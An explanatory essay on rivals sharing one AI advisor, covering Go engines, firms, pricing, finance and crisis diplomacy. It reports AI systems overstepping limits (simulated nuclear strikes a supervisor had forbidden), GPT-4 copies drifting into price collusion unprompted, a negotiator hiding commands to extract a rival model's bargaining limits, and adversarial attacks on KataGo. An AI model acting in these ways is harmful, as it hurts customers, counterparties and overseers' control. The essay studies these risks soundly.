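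Training on ring positions and repeated rounds of attack and defence both protected KataGo against the original ring attack. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, says that finding new attacks against the defended versions took more computing power than finding attacks against an undefended KataGo. Still, the attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into building its opponent.

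Tseng and colleagues expected an AI system to be fairly easy to defend in Go, because the engine is far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and training already consists of playing against an opponent. A language model, by contrast, has to handle any text someone might send it. So their results are a reason to doubt that better average performance will remove such weaknesses from general advisors, although Tseng and colleagues didn't test this.

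KataGo is now much harder to beat in this way. Wu says that it correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network fully reliable in such positions. Nate Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz in 2026 that the well-known trick no longer works. He believes KataGo misjudges many other patterns, most of them harder for people to understand.

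KataGo also adopted transformer networks in 2026. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its announcement *Transformers are here*. The new design alone probably hasn't removed the weakness, since ring attacks also beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer. Someone who copies the published trick will now almost certainly lose to KataGo. Training a new attacker against the latest version might still work, but the most recent version in these tests dates from May 2024.

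### Public flaws and private ones

A flaw that everyone knows about doesn't last long. Morse says KataGo's developers are keen to get positions it misjudges so they can train on them. Once they release a corrected network, every user gets the fix. Until then, users at least know which positions to check for themselves.

If only one rival knows about the flaw, that rival can exploit it against everyone who relies on the advisor. The other users have no reason to distrust the advice, and the developers don't know to fix it. The rival can keep using the same advisor and ignore it only where it is wrong. Monoculture makes the discovery more valuable, because a flaw found once can be used against many opponents.

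But using the flaw may reveal it. If each use has a probability d of exposing the flaw, and developers then repair it at once, the rival can expect to use it 1/d times. If d is 0.9, that is about 1.1 times, so the flaw is worth saving for an important occasion, as chess players save an opening novelty. If d is 0.2, the rival can expect five uses. In Go, d is likely to be high, because players publish their games and anyone can look for the move where the engine went wrong. It is probably lower in contests where the loser has no such record and may blame bad luck.

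Finding a private flaw also requires access to the advisor. Wang and colleagues needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, over a very large number of games, though they didn't need to see its internal workings. Anyone can do this in secret with a program they have downloaded. If the advisor runs only on its developer's computers, the developer could notice a customer sending huge numbers of strange questions, but it could also search for flaws privately and keep them secret.

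A user can reduce the danger by having someone check the advice independently, since even novices can learn to defend against the ring attack once someone explains it. Switching to another product is less reliable. Wu says almost every Go engine people could test had the same weakness.

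## Companies that take the same advice

Good advice helps a company, but it puts the company ahead only if its rivals lack equally good advice. Strategy researchers' standard test for lasting advantages comes from the resource-based view, which Barney set out in *Firm resources and sustained competitive advantage* (1991). On this view, a resource can keep a firm ahead if it is valuable, rare, hard to imitate and hard to replace.

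A shared advisor may be valuable, but it isn't rare. In *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Barney, Barclay Burns of Utah Valley University and the computer scientist David Wingate argue that AI will lift whole markets without uniquely benefiting any one company. Barney told the University of Utah, where he teaches, that every firm will have to respond to AI because it will change how everyone does business.

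Suppose an advisor shows a delivery firm how to cut its costs from $10 to $8 a parcel. If only one firm has the advisor, it can keep the extra $2 or use it to undercut its rivals. If they all have it, competition pushes the price down towards $8 and customers get most of the benefit. A firm that refuses the advisor has costs $2 a parcel higher than its rivals', so every firm has to adopt it, even though none gains an advantage over the others.

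Barney and Reeves think generative AI is more likely to remove a competitive advantage than to create one. For example, a firm with unusually good market analysts loses that edge once its rivals can buy equally good analysis. But they add that AI may increase the value of advantages that rivals can't copy with AI.

The same reasoning applies to what firms build with AI. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) points out that AI makes it affordable for a firm to write software tailored to its own business, but that such software is no longer rare if every firm can afford to write it.

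### What can still separate firms with the same advisor

Two chess players who consult an engine give it the same position, but two companies can give the same advisor very different information, because each knows things about its own customers and costs that the other doesn't. Their private data can therefore be rare even if every company uses the same advisor. McKinsey's *From AI table stakes to AI advantage* argues that firms will stay ahead through data pipelines, models adapted to their needs and AI built into their daily work. McKinsey sells help with such projects, so it has a financial interest in that conclusion.

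*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) offers better evidence, from a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. According to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, every firm received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

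The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mostly in product development and strategy. They were also 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Both groups had the same models, so the models can't have caused the difference.

The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the average gain is a poor guide to what a typical startup gained. It is also unclear how long such an advantage would last, because the researchers created it by showing firms case studies that rivals could read too. According to the resource-based view, knowing where to use AI keeps a firm ahead only as long as that knowledge is hard to copy.

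The choice of advisor can also matter. *Business Arena* (2026) had 15 leading models each run a simulated online shop with $80,000 of starting capital. The best model finished with an average of $188,488 and the worst with $20,856, and 51% of the runs lost money. Human experts designed a strategy that used only information the models could also see, and it reached $436,195. In this test, a company could therefore still gain a great deal by switching advisors or developing its own strategy. In chess, by contrast, the top five engines are almost equally strong and far better than any person.

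### Trials of AI business advice

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI advice on 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half the owners, chosen at random, got a WhatsApp assistant based on GPT-4. They could ask it anything, and it usually answered with three to five practical suggestions. The other half got business training guides, which they seem to have ignored, since only one of the 640 owners later mentioned a guide when describing changes to their business.

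The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made owners who had been performing below the median before the trial do nearly 10% worse. Those who had been above the median may have gained over 15%.

Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that weaker owners more often followed generic suggestions to lower prices or spend more on advertising, while stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One car-wash owner began selling cold drinks to waiting customers, and the owner of an internet café began renting out gaming accessories.

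The team planned the comparison between stronger and weaker owners before seeing the results, so the split is less likely to be due to chance. The explanation for it is less certain, because it comes from exploratory analysis of the messages and owners' reports. Stronger owners might also have had more money to carry out the better ideas. The trial took place in 2023, and a current model might give better advice or ask more about the business before answering.

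*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that language models were much better than experienced managers and investors at predicting how new ventures would do, before anyone knew the outcomes. It concludes that people add value by framing the questions and choosing the data, not by filtering the answers. In Kenya, though, filtering the answers seems to have separated the owners who gained from those who lost.

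The difference may lie in the task. The managers and investors in the forecasting study saw the same standardised information as the models, so they had little to add. The Kenyan owners knew their streets and customers, while GPT-4 had only the local details they typed in. A person is more likely to improve on an advisor's answer if they have relevant information that the advisor lacks.

None of this tests what happens when direct competitors share an advisor. The Kenyan owners worked in many trades across the country, so few can have been competing with one another. A food stall that lowers its prices on the assistant's advice may win customers from its neighbours, but if every stall on the street does the same, they all earn less on each meal and few gain customers.

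To measure this, researchers would need to give an advisor to every shop in some towns and to none in others. New trials instead assign individual businesses to have an advisor or not. Examples include *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, with 600 firms, and Anderson's *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (2026). Many local rivals may already share an advisor. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business.

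### Whether every firm gets the same strategy

The Kenyan assistant gave everyone some generic suggestions, and models may do the same for large companies. Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, asked seven leading models to choose between opposing strategies, such as competing on a distinctive product or on low cost. They gave each model seven such choices, 50 times each.

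Almost all the models chose distinctive products over low costs, using AI to help workers over using it to replace them, and long-term results over short-term ones. They differed clearly only on whether to look for new markets or get more out of existing ones.

The researchers then tried to change the answers of one model, GPT-5. In more than 15,000 trials, they reworded the question, asked for pros and cons or promised a reward. This changed the share of typical answers by less than 2% for the choices about distinctive products and about replacing workers. It had more effect on the other five choices, but mostly because the model's answers depended on which option came first. In another 15,000 trials, they described the company, which might be a bank, a hospital or a technology startup. Adding context changed the share of typical answers by 11% on average, and even detailed descriptions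 only weakened the model's preferences.

Agreement between the models doesn't by itself show that the advice was bad. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split between the options as neutral, but long-term thinking may be right for most companies. They didn't measure how firms that followed the advice performed, or ask human consultants the same questions. Their better evidence against the advice is that it changed so little from company to company. A low-cost strategy has worked very well for firms such as Walmart and Costco, so an advisor that almost never recommends one will sometimes be wrong.

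Companies can also follow the same broad advice in different ways. If an advisor tells two restaurants to stand out, one might specialise in noodles and the other in grilled fish. But if they ask the same model how to stand out, they may get the same idea. Copies of a model often came up with the same idea even when researchers rewarded them for differing. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) reports that in recent benchmarks the leading models wrote coherent business strategies but were weak at responding to competitors and at finding a distinct position.

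If most firms in an industry take the models' advice to make distinctive products, a firm that ignores it and competes on price may have few rivals. This is similar to a chess player choosing a slightly weaker opening that nobody has prepared for. It only works if competing on price is profitable, which the firm would have to judge for itself.

One study of real work found less convergence than these tests suggest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) found that the code people submitted to data-science contests had become more alike in its wording, but saw no sign that their approaches had. Contestants have a strong reason to look for an approach that others have missed, and their scores give them quicker feedback on whether it works than corporate strategists usually get.

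### Why sellers can all gain from a shared advisor

So far, companies have lost their competitive advantage by sharing an advisor. But unlike two chess players, competing sellers can all benefit from the same advice, because one seller's gain need not be another's loss. If the advice leads them all to charge more, they gain at their customers' expense.

Joseph Harrington, an economist who studies collusion, showed how this can happen without any agreement between competitors. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), an outside supplier sells competing firms a program that adjusts their prices to changes in demand. The supplier designs the program that firms will pay the most for and isn't trying to help them collude.

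In a simplified example of the mechanism, two shops have no costs, and each sells a − 2p + r units per day, where a is the level of demand, p is the shop's own price and r is its rival's price. Demand is 6 on quiet days and 18 on busy days, and the two kinds of day are equally common.

| | Price on quiet days | Price on busy days | Average daily profit per shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shop designs its own program | $2 | $6 | $40 |
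| Both use the supplier's program | $1 | $7 | $41 |
| The shops collude fully | $3 | $9 | $45 |

A shop that couldn't tell quiet days from busy ones would do best to charge $4 every day. It would earn $32 against a rival using either of the first two programs. The supplier can therefore charge each shop up to $9 a day for the program in the second row ($41 − $32), but only $8 for one that copies the first row.

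If a shop designed its own program and its rival charged $7 on busy days, the shop would charge $6.25 to win some of the rival's customers. The supplier has no reason to build in this undercutting, because it expects the rival to be using its program too.

As in Harrington's model, the program doesn't raise the average price, which is still $4. But customers pay more on the days they most want to buy, and they are worse off overall. The result also requires that the shops can't build such a program cheaply themselves. If they could, each would do slightly better by dropping the supplier and undercutting its rival.

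### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing programs can also reach high prices when each firm uses its own program. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that set prices with Q-learning, a simple learning method. Each program kept a table of the long-run profit it could expect from each price, given the prices both firms had just charged. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another. After each choice, it updated the table with the result.

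The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 if the firms compete fully and 1 if together they earn as much as a monopolist would. The programs typically reached 0.7 to 0.9, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate.

The programs had also learned to punish undercutting. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. A program that undercut its rival lost more afterwards than it had briefly gained. Human cartels rely on the same threat to stop their members from cutting prices.

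These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, which would take far too long for most businesses if the programs had to learn in the market. They also faced very simple conditions. With more competitors, the profit gain was smaller but still well above zero.

Language models don't need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a similar simulation. They told each copy to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and said nothing about cooperating. The copies quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions, which a manager might think harmless, had a large effect on the prices. The models' written reasoning often included concerns about starting a price war.

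So a company could end up with a pricing policy that nobody there chose. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that training gives language models strategic tendencies that neither the developer nor the user picked. Rivals' prices also needn't be identical for the companies to coordinate. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five simulated firms that all used GPT-4 chose different production levels and still showed signs of coordinating.

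### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. German stations have to report their price changes, so researchers can follow prices minute by minute. Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first released in 2020. They couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly changed their behaviour, for example by adjusting prices more often and responding faster to rivals.

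In the 2020 version, stations that adopted the software raised their profit margins by about 9% on average, but only if they had a competitor nearby. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, the margins of stations with no local competitor should have risen too.

In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't rise if only one adopted the software, but rose by about 28% if both did. The increase began roughly a year after both had adopted it, as we would expect if the programs needed time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable.

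Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't. To reduce this problem, the researchers relied on decisions by brands' headquarters, which are less likely to reflect conditions at any one station. They also inferred adoption from changes in behaviour, which are an imperfect sign of it, and couldn't tell whether both stations in a pair had bought from the same supplier. So the study is good evidence that competing programs can raise prices, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from stations using the same program.

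### RealPage and the laws that followed

Many competing American landlords got rent recommendations from the same software company, RealPage. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it private data about their leases and that its software used this data to recommend rents to their competitors.

In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed that its software would stop using competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. The company may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old. It also agreed to remove or redesign features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. Competing landlords can still use the same software.

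A federal appeals court had drawn a similar line a few months earlier, in August 2025. Guests of Las Vegas hotels had sued because several of the hotels set room prices with the same software. The court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels don't break antitrust law merely by each deciding to license the same product. On appeal, the guests weren't claiming that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

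New York and California have gone further. New York passed a law in October 2025 that bans landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It bans using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrict competition, and pressuring anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. Enforcers now expect companies to check for such problems themselves. Ballestero and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who said in 2026 that a company with a serious AI policy must ask "whether the tool facilitates coordination with competitors".

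These rules mostly deal with pooled data and agreements. The programs in the simulations needed neither, since they responded only to prices that any competitor could see. Two shops that separately ask the same language model what to charge, and give it only public information, could therefore end up charging higher prices without clearly breaking the law.

### Crowded trades

In financial markets, acting alike can hurt the companies themselves. In the week of 6 August 2007, many hedge funds that picked shares with mathematical models lost a lot of money, although the stock market as a whole moved fairly little. Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities fund lost about 30% in a week.

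*What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructed the events by simulating a simple strategy of this type, which bought shares that had recently done badly and bet against ones that had done well. The strategy lost 1.2% on the Tuesday, 2.8% on the Wednesday and 2.9% on the Thursday, then regained 5.9% on the Friday. Funds borrowed to multiply such returns. At the level of borrowing that Khandani and Lo considered typical, the strategy would have lost about a quarter of its capital in those first three days.

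Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds had to raise cash quickly and sold their holdings. This pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned. Those funds then lost money and sold shares to reduce their borrowing, which pushed prices down further. The Friday rebound supports this account, because prices should recover after forced selling but not after bad news about the companies. Khandani and Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so the account is still an inference.

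The funds had bought many of the same shares without sharing an advisor, because they had built their own models from much the same data and published research. Each fund could check how risky its own holdings were, but not how many others held them. A shared AI model could produce the same overlap among far more investors.

Regulators have warned about this for several years. Ballestero and colleagues quote Gary Gensler, then head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying in 2023 that AI could "promote herding" if investors all got the same signal from one underlying model. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and all sell in a crisis. It added that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk.

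The Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that most authorities were still at an early stage of tracking which AI models and suppliers firms depend on. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of the UK's House of Commons urged regulators to run stress tests designed for AI. Both bodies were warning about what might happen, and neither had identified a crisis caused by firms using the same AI models.

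### How market rules can break up a consensus

In August 2007, falling prices made the crowding worse by forcing funds to sell. In many ordinary markets, price changes reduce crowding, because buyers who crowd around one supplier drive up its price and then look elsewhere. This effect could become important if people leave their shopping to AI. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews early evidence that AI buyers concentrate on a few products and that a model update can substantially shift market shares.

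*When Shippers Become Algorithms* tests how long such a consensus lasts. In its simulation, 50 companies used language models to choose among 20 trucking firms every day for 30 days. Each model ranked its top three. If the first was full, the load went to the second, and if that was full too, to the third. A trucking firm that turned work away raised its price the next day.

On the first day, the most popular firm was the first choice of between 14 and 37 of the 50 companies, depending on the run. The three most popular firms received 79% of first choices on average, but their share had fallen to 42% by the end of the month. Random choice would have given them 18%, so the models' shared preferences still had an effect, but a much smaller one.

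In one run, the early favourite received 74% of first choices on day one and about 12% by the end. Within 13 days, its price reached the maximum the market allowed. Companies it turned away tried newer firms with no customer ratings, which then earned ratings that reflected their real quality.

Capacity limits caused most of this correction. When the researchers made prices respond only a fifth as fast, the favourite lost customers more slowly but ended up with a similar share. The correction also raised the average price that companies paid from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved their average gain from each load.

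Dividing the companies among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made no clear difference, because all three models tended to choose the same trucking firm. Replacing customer ratings with each firm's true reliability didn't help either. Showing the models how much room each trucking firm had left that day helped most. The top three firms' share then settled at 29%, and the companies' average gain roughly doubled. The models no longer had to guess what the others were doing, because they could see which fleets were nearly full.

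The length of the list also mattered with OpenAI's model. The top three firms' share stayed around 26–31% when each company saw ten or fewer randomly chosen firms, but rose to 43% when each saw all twenty. With Anthropic's model, the share never rose above 31%. So a platform could limit crowding by showing each customer a shorter list, though only with some models.

The simulation probably overstates how strongly real companies would agree at first, since all 50 simulated companies gave their models nearly identical instructions. It may also make the recovery look too easy, because the trucking firms followed a fixed pricing rule and couldn't try to influence the models. A real firm could learn which listings the models tend to choose, write its own to match, and use its own pricing program.

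## Diplomacy and crisis bargaining

Two governments in a dispute can both gain from an agreement, because a war would destroy some of what they are disputing. They keep secrets from each other, such as how well their weapons work and how much they would give up to avoid a war. A shared advisor could help them agree on how a war would probably turn out. But it can't make them tell the truth or keep their promises, and it could lead both into the same mistake.

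### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the settlement they expect it to produce.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost them c_A and c_B. A expects p − c_A from a war, so it should accept any share x at least that large. B expects 1 − p − c_B, so it should let A have anything up to p + c_B. Both therefore prefer a deal to war if:

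p − c_A ≤ x ≤ p + c_B

If the two sides agree on p, A's chance of winning, and war has any cost for them, some division always leaves both better off than fighting. If they disagree, there may be no such division. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, B puts A's chance at 0.4, and war would cost each of them 0.1. A demands at least 0.6 and B concedes at most 0.5, so they cannot reach a deal.

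If both sides trust a shared advisor that estimates A's chance of winning at 0.55, any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.65 is better than war for both. Partial trust can also be enough, because a deal exists whenever their estimates differ by no more than their combined losses from fighting, which are 0.2 here. If each side moved only a third of the way towards 0.55, A would demand at least 0.55 and B would concede up to 0.55, so a deal would just be possible.

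How much the advisor helps depends on why the two sides disagree. If one side has misread public facts, such as the size of the other's army, better analysis could correct the mistake. But Fearon argues that rational leaders miscalculate their relative power because each knows things that the other doesn't. An advisor can't settle that kind of disagreement from public sources alone, so someone would have to give it the private information.

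### What the advisor can't fix

Governments have good reasons to mislead an advisor that their rival also trusts. If A exaggerates its strength and the advisor's estimate of A's chance of winning a war rises from 0.55 to 0.65, the range of possible deals moves by 0.1 in A's favour. B knows this, so it will discount any estimate that relies on A's word. A may also want to hide a real strength, such as a new weapon, because revealing it would give B time to prepare.

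The second problem is that nobody can force a state to keep its promises. Suppose A would win a war today with probability 0.4, but its economy is growing and in ten years that probability will be 0.8. Each side would still lose 0.1 by fighting, and a war would settle the dispute for good. B can expect 0.5 by fighting now. If B waits, A will be able to insist on at least 0.7, leaving B with 0.3 or less. A would promise B a permanent share of 0.55, since A expects only 0.3 from a war today. But once A is stronger it will have reason to demand more, so B may attack now.

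Neither side has made a mistake in this example, so an advisor has nothing to correct. It could even make things worse, because B would learn from an accurate forecast of A's rise that time is running out. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to AI itself, warning that a state might attack a rival close to building a superintelligent system because no one could enforce a promise about how the rival would use it.

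Some goals also conflict outright. Fearon mentions disputes over which prince should take a throne, since a throne can't be divided. He doubts that such disputes explain many wars, because states can usually add a payment, take turns or draw lots. A harder case is a leader who personally gains from war, for example by staying in office. If A's chance of winning is 0.55 and its leader gains 0.15 from the war itself, instead of losing 0.1, A will demand at least 0.70. B will concede only 0.65, so they fight even though they agree on every fact.

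### A mediator that advises each side privately

An advisor that both sides consult can coordinate their moves as well as supply forecasts. In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann introduced the idea now called correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of moves at random, using odds that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own move. With the right odds, no player gains by disobeying as long as the others obey.

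The course notes *Correlated equilibrium* give an example that fits a military standoff. Two states, A and B, can each hold back or press on. The table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A presses on | 3, 0 | −10, −10 |

The mediator tells both A and B to hold back ten times in twelve. It tells only A to press on once in twelve, and only B once in twelve. If A hears "press on", it knows that B will hold back, so obeying gives it 3, while holding back would give it 2. If A hears "hold back", there is a 10 in 11 chance that B heard the same. Obeying then gives A 1.82 on average, the same as pressing on (3 × 10/11 − 10 × 1/11), so A has no reason to disobey.

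Without a mediator, the two states could each press on at random one time in eleven. Their payoffs would average 1.82, and they would collide in about one crisis in 121. With the mediator, their payoffs average 1.92 and they never collide.

This works only if the advice stays private. If A could see B's instructions, it would know in ten cases out of twelve that B would hold back, and it would press on to get 3 instead of 2. B would do the same if it could see A's.

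### Getting the two sides to admit weakness

In the standoff, neither side's strength is secret. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies a mediator who has to ask each side how strong it is, can't check the answers and can't enforce anything. The following example is worked out from that model. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. War shrinks the prize from 1 to 0.7. Two equally strong sides split what is left, and a strong side takes all of it against a weak one.

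| What the two sides report | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an equal split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 0.7 for the strong side in 62.5% of cases and an equal split in the rest |
| Both strong | Proposes an equal split half the time and otherwise walks away, which means war |

A strong side offered an equal split can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. There is a four-in-seven chance that the opponent is strong, so fighting would bring 0.5 on average, no more than the offer. A weak side gains nothing by bluffing, because the risk of war with a strong opponent offsets the larger share it might win from a weak one.

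The overall chance of war is 12.5%. If the mediator had to reveal what each side reported, a strong side would never accept an equal split with a weak one. Bluffing would become more tempting, the mediator would have to walk away more often to deter it, and the chance of war would rise to 20%. Hörner and colleagues prove that a mediator who can keep secrets prevents as many wars as an arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement. But their model covers only a single division of the prize, so it doesn't address the risk that a state breaks the deal later.

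Human mediators already work this way when they shuttle between the parties. Hörner and colleagues cite figures showing that 30% of international crises from 1918 to 2001 had a mediator, and 46% of those from 1990 onwards. For an AI system to do the job, both governments would have to trust it with their secrets, which is hard if its owner can read both sides' queries. The system would also have to quit some disputes in which it could still propose a deal. A product trained to be as helpful as possible might not quit, and if the parties knew it would always keep trying, a weak party could safely pretend to be strong.

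Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this kind of mediator on people. In one version, the two players sent messages about their strength directly to each other. In another, they sent them to a computer that followed the best possible plan, which the researchers had explained to everyone. People were more honest with the computer, especially in admitting weakness, but they didn't reach peace any more often.

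The plan was fragile. A strong player is only just willing to accept an equal split, so if even a few weak players claim to be strong, the strong player does better by fighting. Casella and colleagues found that departing from the plan barely lowered people's own payoffs but caused many more conflicts. People don't reliably follow recommendations in the standoff game either. *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024) found that how often people followed them varied significantly both within and between the public and private versions, although the two offered the same expected payoff. A government that doubts its rival will follow the advice has less reason to follow it itself.

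### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and their agreements are not binding. Meta's program Cicero reached human-level play in 2022. It combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning system and needed extensive training on human games (*Democratizing Diplomacy*, 2025).

Meta designed Cicero's messages to match its plans, so Cicero generally didn't lie about what it was about to do, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). This doesn't guarantee that it would keep its promises, because a player can describe its plans truthfully and later change them, which is the commitment problem.

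In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games of Diplomacy between the AI Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the people through strategy, but was poor at persuasion and deception. Its success is therefore better evidence about planning moves than about reaching agreements. The people it played against also had no comparable AI to advise them.

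### The same model on both sides of the table

A large negotiation competition comes closer to the case of a shared advisor, because every AI negotiator in it ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiator. The negotiators then held about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

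Negotiators using the same model still got widely different results. Those with warm instructions reached deals more often, but those with more forceful instructions got more out of the deals they reached. The researchers didn't assign the instructions at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways.

The negotiator that claimed the most value did so by cheating, hiding commands in its messages that made the other side's model reveal its bargaining position. The other negotiators rated it among the worst to deal with, in the bottom 4%, and it didn't win overall. The best all-round entry told the model to prepare thoroughly before negotiating and to guard its notes against this kind of attack. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for total value created, the share it kept and the other side's satisfaction.

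GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones may be harder to trick. But the attack shows why a government that tells an AI system its real bargaining limits has to worry that a rival could trick the system into revealing them.

Newer contests use harder cases and a mix of systems. *PieArena* (2026) has AI agents negotiate realistic business-school cases, and *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts nine language models into a market alongside conventional negotiating programs. But a failed sale does the parties little harm, while a breakdown in an international crisis can do damage that outweighs the value of any deal.

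### Which models advise escalation

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven models 400 scenarios written by experts, varying the countries involved. Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama model recommended force much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models differed less on questions about cooperation and alliances, and those differences weren't statistically significant.

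The advice also depended on which country was asking. When the only choices were to use force or not, three models advised the United States and Britain to use it more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. Adding a middle option, such as threatening force, led some models to choose the extremes less often. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to compare the advice with, so these are differences in tendency, and a more forceful answer isn't necessarily worse.

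A second test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), put 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, ERNIE chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8% of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23%. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

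A model that was cautious in a crisis wasn't always cooperative elsewhere. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of crisis answers, more than any other model, but declined to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate this reluctance to cooperate. When the researchers let models reject all the options on a sample of arms-control questions, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating under conditions.

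The models were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, changing the order of the options each time. The five answers were all the same on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged over the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the state asking was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Some of that gap could reflect real differences in doctrine.

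Two rivals using the same model may therefore get different advice about the same crisis, just because they are different countries or because the model's answers vary from one run to the next. Language can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game where launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the opponent couldn't retaliate. The table shows how often three of them launched when they were already winning and had no need to.

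| | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

The language the model reasoned in mattered most. In a follow-up test using the same English prompt, Claude launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned civilians or morality, although the prompt never did.

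Touchent presented the task as a board game because some models refuse direct questions about nuclear strikes. Touchent also told the models that their leaders expected them to win. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence of what the models would advise a real government. The differences between languages are more informative, because the game was the same in every language.

### Simulated crises

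Single questions can't capture how each side in a crisis reacts to the other. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) had models run simulated countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most had rare runs that ended in extreme violence. Even in neutral scenarios, only GPT-4 de-escalated much. People in similar exercises tend to be more cautious. One suggested explanation, which nobody had tested, is that the models learned from the work of scholars, who write more about how states escalate than about how they calm down. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar results, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

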